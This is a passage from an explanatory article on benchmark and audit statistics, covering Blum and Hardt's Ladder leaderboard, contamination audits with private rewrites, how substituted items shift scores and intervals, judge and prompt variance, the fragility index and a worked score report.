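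The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. If the margin is one point and the best score so far is 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% still shows as 80%, while one that scores 81.2% shows as 81%, because the method also rounds to the nearest margin. Random lists soon stop setting records, since each record makes the next one less likely, so the attacker gets little information. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error is at most of the order of

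(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 answers, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by only 11%, whereas √(k/n) grows tenfold.

The margin is hard to choose in advance, because a large one hides real progress and a small one leaks information about the test set. Blum and Hardt's second version calculates it from the data as s/√n, where n is the number of test items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. If the two submissions disagree on a tenth of 4,000 items, the margin is about half a percentage point.

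Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition through this version of the Ladder, and the top ten barely changed. The participants had done little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the proof and from a simulated attack, in which the Ladder kept the leaderboard's error small and Kaggle's usual scoring did not.

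The Ladder is weaker against a participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require roughly ten times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which doesn't rely on participants using only one account.

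None of this protects against substitution. The proof assumes that the hidden items are a random sample, and the Ladder will publish an inflated score like any other improvement. The Ladder can also magnify a small change. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the best score is 80% and a new score must beat it by more than one point. A submission with 810 correct answers is exactly one point better, so the leaderboard still shows 80%. If one item that the submission got wrong is replaced with one it gets right, it has 811 correct answers and the displayed score rises to 81%.

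### Comparing public questions with private rewrites

Many benchmarks are already public, so holding their items back is no longer possible. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, test whether the published wording of such questions flatters a model. They compare each public question with two new private versions, which change the wording but keep the numbers, facts and answer. For each question,

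public advantage = score on the public version − average score on the two private versions

If a model correctly answers the public version of a question but only one of its two rewrites, its advantage on that question is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The audit averages this advantage over all the questions. Rewriting can make a question harder, so Opoku and Banahene also wrote 100 questions that had never been public and measured the same advantage on those.

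An audit of five small open models used 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. The ten average gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

That result offers limited reassurance because the audit can miss a real advantage. The audit counts a gap as an advantage only if it is clearly above zero both before and after allowing for the effect of rewriting. In simulations with a planted advantage of ten points, this rule detected the advantage in only 5% of the maths audits and 11% of the science audits. Without the allowance, the figures were 96% and 100%, but a detection could then mean only that the rewrites were harder. With 800 audited questions and 200 never-public ones, the full rule detected the advantage in 58% of the maths audits and 87% of the science audits.

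Opoku and Banahene also deliberately leaked 100 of the maths problems to four small models by training them on the public wording. Compared with problems they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. That left a gap of only about 6 points for the audit to detect. An estimated 76% of the gain carried over to the rewrites, with an interval from 50% to 113%. A value above 100% means that accuracy rose more on the rewrites than on the leaked wording, as happened in one of the four models, reversing the gap.

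The rewritten science questions kept the answer options word for word, so a model that had memorised the right option could recognise it in every version. As a result, after a leak that raised one model's accuracy by 49 points, the measured gap was −2 points. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options too, about 20 points of the gain remained.

The same limitation applies to substitution. If a maintainer had reworded public questions to suit one model, rewording them again should remove the benefit, and a large enough audit could detect the drop in score. But if the maintainer had added whole questions that the model already knew how to answer, the model would probably answer the reworded versions correctly too, and its score would barely change. Detecting that requires new questions drawn from the same population. GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K, comes close to this. According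 to Opoku and Banahene, some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same.

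## Do error bars cover this risk, and what should a report state?

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover the risk that someone replaces items to change a score, because it accounts only for the variation that comes from drawing items at random. The bank's model scores 80% on 1,000 borrowers, with a 95% interval from 77.5% to 82.5%. If someone replaces 50 borrowers whom it misjudged with 50 whom it judges correctly, the model's score rises to 85%, and the same formula gives an interval from 82.8% to 87.2%. This interval is slightly narrower and excludes the original 80%.

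According to *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measuring AI, larger tests and tighter intervals reduce the error in estimating performance on items like those in the benchmark. They don't show whether the score carries over to other wordings, task formats and conditions of use.

### How many chosen items equal one standard error?

Choosing k items can shift accuracy by up to k/n, while the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting the two equal and multiplying both sides by n gives

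k = √(n × p(1 − p))

At an accuracy of 80%, this is 0.4 × √n.

| Items in the test | Standard error | Chosen items that shift accuracy by one standard error | Share of the test | Largest shift from choosing 1% of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 4 | 4% | 0.25 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | about 13 | 1.3% | 0.8 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 40 | 0.4% | 2.5 standard errors |

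A larger test protects against someone who can plant only a fixed number of items. Thirteen chosen items can move the score on a 100-item test by 13 points, but the score on a 10,000-item test by only 0.13 points, a third of that test's standard error.

A longer test does not protect against a fixed share of bad items. If one contributor supplies 1% of the files, or a faulty filter skews 1% of the questions, the score can shift by up to one point however long the test is. Meanwhile, the standard error keeps shrinking as the test grows, so the interval narrows around a score that may be wrong. On 10,000 items, a one-point shift exceeds the 0.8-point margin of a 95% interval.

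Random replacements do far less damage than chosen ones. Suppose a maintainer removes 20 of 1,000 items at random and adds 20 random new ones. Each swap has a 16% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one and a 16% chance of doing the opposite, so many of the changes cancel out. The typical change in accuracy is

√(2k × p(1 − p)) / n = 0.25 percentage points

Replacing 20 items at random typically changes accuracy by 0.25 points, but replacing 20 deliberately chosen items can change it by 2 points because they all move the score in the same direction. With 80 replacements, the typical random change only doubles, to 0.5 points, while the largest change from chosen items rises to 8 points.

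### An interval with room for suspect items

A reader who can put a limit k on the number of suspect items can widen the interval to allow for them:

score ± (1.96 × standard error + k/n)

If up to 10 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers are suspect, the interval grows from 77.5%–82.5% to 76.5%–83.5%. This adds the full one-point risk to each side, which is safer because someone who chose the items would have pushed the score the same way every time. Statisticians usually combine independent random errors by adding their squares, but that would give a narrower interval, which could be too narrow. If the only worry is that somebody inflated the score, only the lower end needs to move, giving 76.5%–82.5%.

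The limit k has to come from evidence, because the interval is only as reliable as k. That evidence could be the number of files without source documents, the number of items listed in a change log, or a random check. If an auditor compares a random 100 of the 1,000 files with their sources and finds nothing wrong, up to about 28 substitutions remain plausible, and the interval becomes 74.7% to 85.3%. The check and the original interval can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the guarantee drops from 95% to 90%.

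For a group of n_g people, the allowance is k/n_g. For the employer with 60 minority and 940 majority applicants, allowing for two suspect files in each group adds 3.3 points to the minority's 12.6-point margin, widening its interval from 32%–58% to 29%–61%. The majority's interval stays at about 57%–63%.

### Getting the random part right

The part of the interval that covers random error can also be unreliable, especially on short tests. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many items approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests of models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

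The formula fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the standard error it gives is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues show this on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. They recommend either the 1927 Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian calculation. Both put the lower end of the interval at about 84% for 20 correct answers out of 20.

Neither of these accounts for deliberately chosen items. If a model answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly and someone replaced the four it got wrong with questions it could answer, it would also score 20 out of 20. The interval would start at 84%, which excludes the model's original score of 80%.

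When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends working with the difference on each question instead of comparing two separate scores. Take the earlier example in which A gets 410 of 500 questions right and B gets 404, and suppose that both are right on 384, only A on 26 and only B on 20. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the gap a standard error of 2.5 points. The paired calculation uses only the questions on which the models differ:

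standard error of the gap ≈ √(26 + 20) / 500 = 1.4 points

The 95% interval for A's lead of 1.2 points runs from −1.5 to +3.9. Because the interval includes zero, readers have reason not to rely on the lead, which four replacements could reverse.

On a test of 5,000 questions with the same proportions, the interval runs from 0.4 to 2.0 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be luck. Yet replacing 31 chosen questions, 0.6% of the test, would still put B ahead, and replacing nine would make the interval reach zero. To allow for k suspect questions, a reader can add 2k/n to each side of the interval.

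The standard error needs another correction when questions come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and misreading a passage may lead a model to miss several of its questions. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this. If the answers within each passage always agreed, the 9,622 questions would carry only as much information as 588 independent questions. On results from Anthropic models, the correction about tripled DROP's standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths questions in several languages.

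Grouping also affects how to count replacements. Replacing one DROP passage replaces about 16 questions, so the report should state how many passages and how many questions were replaced.

### What repeated runs can and can't measure

Part of a score's error comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces this part. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds in total, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

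NIST recommends stating whether an interval is for benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on the exact questions in the test, or for generalized accuracy, where the interval also accounts for which questions were drawn. Its researchers ran 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An interval for benchmark accuracy is still correct after items are replaced, but only for the altered test.

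The NIST guide also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data. They can also show whether a model's failures are spread over many questions or concentrated in a few. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables and one about formal logic. Results on the table questions varied less between repeated attempts, but more between questions, than results on the logic questions. Choosing items would probably be easier for the table questions, since a past result better predicts whether a model will get the same question right again.

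A separate draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comments until March 31, 2026. It covers evaluations of language models and AI agents, and NIST intends the practices to be voluntary.

### Variation from prompts and judges

Many tests use a second language model, called a judge, to mark the answers. A different judge, or a differently worded prompt, can give a different score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds these sources to the error calculation. In simplified form, for N items, V prompt wordings and M judges,

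variance of the score ≈ item variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/M + mixed terms

With one prompt and one judge, adding items shrinks the first term but leaves the second and third unchanged. Messing simulated this with a language model judging matches from Chatbot Arena. With a sample of 2,000 matches, the ordinary 95% interval contained the target value only 78% of the time, less often than with a sample of 100. The interval had narrowed around the score from one judge and one prompt, much as it narrows around the wrong score when a fixed share of items is bad. The target was the average of three judges and five prompts, so the result shows that one combination is a poor substitute for all fifteen, but not how well the fifteen match human opinion.

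The size of the problem depends on the test. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance, while prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts roughly halved the standard error but cost nine times as much. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompts for less than 3%.

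Some leaderboards' error bars leave out even the variation between questions. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents, bases its published intervals on repeated runs of the same tasks. By Messing's count, these intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once he allowed for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that runs the agent), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

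Messing also calculates what a developer gains by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score. With K equally good versions, the expected gain is the average maximum of K random errors, which is about two standard errors when K is 27. On a sample of Arena matches, that came to 56 points with one judge and one prompt, and 32 points with three judges and five prompts. The published version's interval doesn't show that the other 26 were tested. Better measurement reduces this gain, but a reader still needs to know how many versions the developer tried.

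### The flip count and its medical precedent

The flip count closely resembles the fragility index for clinical trials, which Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) proposed in *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*. The index is the smallest number of patients whose outcome would have to change from "no event" to "event", such as a heart attack, for a significant result to stop being significant.

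They give two invented trials with nearly the same p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. In the first, one of 100 patients on the drug has a heart attack, compared with nine of 100 on the placebo (p = 0.02). One more heart attack in the drug group raises the p-value to 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the index is 1. In the second, 200 of 4,000 patients on the drug have heart attacks, compared with 250 of 4,000 on the placebo (again p = 0.02). One more heart attack in the drug group barely changes this p-value, and the index is about 9.

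Walsh and colleagues then calculated the index for 399 trials from leading medical journals. The median index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53% of the trials that clearly reported how many patients they had lost track of, that number was greater than the index, so the missing patients' outcomes could have decided whether the result was significant.

Critics reply that the index adds little. *Randomised Controlled Trials* (2022), an editorial based on simulations, calls it merely a transformation of the p-value. In *Fragility index is too fragile* (2017), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, Simon Gates objects that it keeps attention on statistical significance. In *Dismantling the Fragility Index* (2020), Potter argues that it unfairly penalises small trials for reaching the same significance level with fewer events, and recommends sensitivity analyses instead.

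The evidence on how closely the fragility index follows the p-value is mixed. *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates* reports a correlation of −0.857 across 66 trials on premature babies. *The fragility index*, a review of head and neck cancer trials, reports only −0.367. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures whether the rankings agree and the second measures whether the values lie near a straight line. If the index always fell as the p-value rose, but along a curve, the second measure would show a weaker correlation than the first.

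For two models on the same test, the connection is easy to write down. If d is the number of questions that exactly one of them answers correctly,

flip count ≈ (A's lead in standard errors) × √d / 2

On a given test, the flip count therefore rises and falls with statistical significance, as the critics say, but across tests it also depends on d. A lead that just reaches significance has a flip count of about 7 when d is 46 and about 21 when d is 460. If luck were the only risk, Potter's argument would apply, and the two leads would deserve similar trust.

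When people can alter test items, the flip count is more useful than a p-value because a reader can compare it with the number of items that somebody could have altered. For example, a flip count of 5 helps a reader decide whether ten missing files matter, which a p-value of 0.02 can't do. Walsh and colleagues' index became informative in the same way when compared with the number of missing patients.

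Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, defend the index but criticise how it picks patients. They accept that it rests on largely the same idea as the p-value, but think it useful because it expresses the result in people instead of probabilities. They object that the patients whose outcomes could reverse a result may be very unusual. In their example, changing seven outcomes would make the result of an 800-patient trial significant, but all seven have to come from the 15 patients in the control group who had an event.

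Their alternative is to find the smallest group size at which more than half of all possible groups could reverse the result. For the employer with 1,000 applicants, changing the decisions on two well-chosen people lifts the ratio above 0.8, but a randomly chosen group would need about 30 people. The larger number is a better guide to the danger from random clerical errors, but someone making deliberate substitutions will look for those unusual cases, so the smaller number is the right guide to that danger.

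Walter, Thabane and Briel (2020), in *The fragility of trial results involves more than statistical significance alone*, also warn that the few changes needed may be unlikely to occur. Walter and Thabane helped propose the original index. All three want researchers to consider the size of the effect and the stability of its estimate too. For a benchmark, that means reporting the lead alongside the flip count, because a lead of 0.1 points may not matter to a buyer even if reversing it would take many items.

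### Giving every doubtful case to the other side

Researchers can also test whether a conclusion depends on the specific items they have reason to doubt. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Proves You Wrong* for Lit2Test, a benchmark in which language models propose small experiments. Four models each wrote one proposal for each of 200 sets of research papers. A judge model compared 1,200 pairs of proposals and was shown each pair in both orders.

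In 250 of the comparisons, the judge changed its choice when the order changed, or called a tie in at least one of the two orders. Wang and colleagues left these out of the main ranking, which put GPT-5.2 first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They then resampled the comparisons 10,000 times and got the same ranking every time. They also resampled whole sets of papers, because the six comparisons in each set are related. This made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking again never changed.

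For their worst-case check, they awarded all 250 doubtful comparisons to the lower-ranked model of each pair. GPT-5.2 had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 90 to 38, with 72 doubtful cases, but lost by 90 to 110 under this rule. GLM-5 likewise fell behind DeepSeek-V3.2. The top two models still beat the bottom two by at least 86 comparisons out of 200.

Chance variation from resampling therefore wouldn't reverse the ranking within each pair of neighbours, but some readings of the doubtful cases could. Such a reversal is unlikely to happen by accident, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have to win at least 63 of the 72 doubtful comparisons to overtake GPT-5.2. The division into a top two and a bottom two doesn't depend on the doubtful cases.

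This check covers only the comparisons that Wang and colleagues had marked as doubtful. A second judge model agreed with the first on about 80% of the 950 comparisons where the first had been consistent, so some of the other 20% might also be doubtful. But both judges produced the same overall ranking, which makes it less likely that the ranking depends on the choice of judge.

### A worked score report

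The bank's report could fit in one table. The test's history and the comparison with an older model are invented, and the scores come from the model in the earlier examples.

| Entry | What the bank reports |
|---|---|
| Test version | Version 2.1, with a hash published before scoring; four files corrected since version 2.0 |
| Who chose the items | An outside auditor drew 1,000 borrowers at random from the bank's list of 20,000 loans |
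| Models tried | Three versions, of which the bank had named this one in advance |
| Suspect items | Ten files without source documents: seven in group A, three in group B |
| Accuracy | 800 of 1,000, or 80%; 95% interval 77.5% to 82.5%, or 76.5% to 83.5% allowing for the ten files |
| Lead over the old model | 2.0 points; paired interval −0.1 to 4.1; flip count 11 replacements |
| Selection rates | A: 400 of 800, or 50% (46.5% to 53.5%); B: 84 of 200, or 42% (35.2% to 48.8%) |
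| Selection-rate ratio | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.00); flip count for "at least 0.8": five replacements in group B, which are 0.5% of the test and 2.5% of the group |
| True-positive rates | A: 380 of 500, or 76% (72% to 80%); B: 62 of 100, or 62% (52% to 72%) |
| Item-level results | Available to the auditor now; public, without personal details, when the bank retires the test |

The ratio of 0.84 passes the usual threshold, but the flip count of five is smaller than the number of suspect files. Those files may not be the ones that affect the ratio most, so the bank should work out the worst case for them specifically. Suppose the three files in group B show approvals, the seven in group A show refusals, and all ten replaced files of people who got the opposite decision. The true approval rates would then be 81 of 200 in group B and 407 of 800 in group A, giving a ratio of 0.796. The bank can't rule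 out a fail until it has found more of the documents, though confirming one of the group B files would bring the worst case back to 0.806.

Item-level results let other people check nearly all of these calculations. They can pair the models' answers, group related items, find the flip count and look at the items that decide it. They can also look for faulty questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used public item-level results from 102 language models to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with a model's ability. Many of the questions with low discrimination had wrong answers in the key. The same method might expose a question someone added to favour one weak model, because stronger models would do unexpectedly badly on it.

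Publishing these results carries risks, especially for a held-out test. A developer that knows its model's answers and sees which ones were marked correct can work out much of the hidden key. On yes-or-no questions, a single submission would reveal the whole key, while the attack that Blum and Hardt describe needs hundreds. The results also show which items lower each model's score, and anyone planning a substitution needs that list. In a fairness audit, each row describes a person, and others may be able to identify that person from a few details even without a name.

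A test's holder can avoid most of this drawback by publishing counts instead of rows. For two models, it need only publish how many items both got right, only A got right, only B got right and both got wrong. From these four counts, a reader can calculate the paired interval and the flip count without learning the answer to any particular item. For a selection-rate ratio, the number of people in each group and the number selected from each are enough. Someone outside the organisation still needs to see the full rows to check whether the items are sound.
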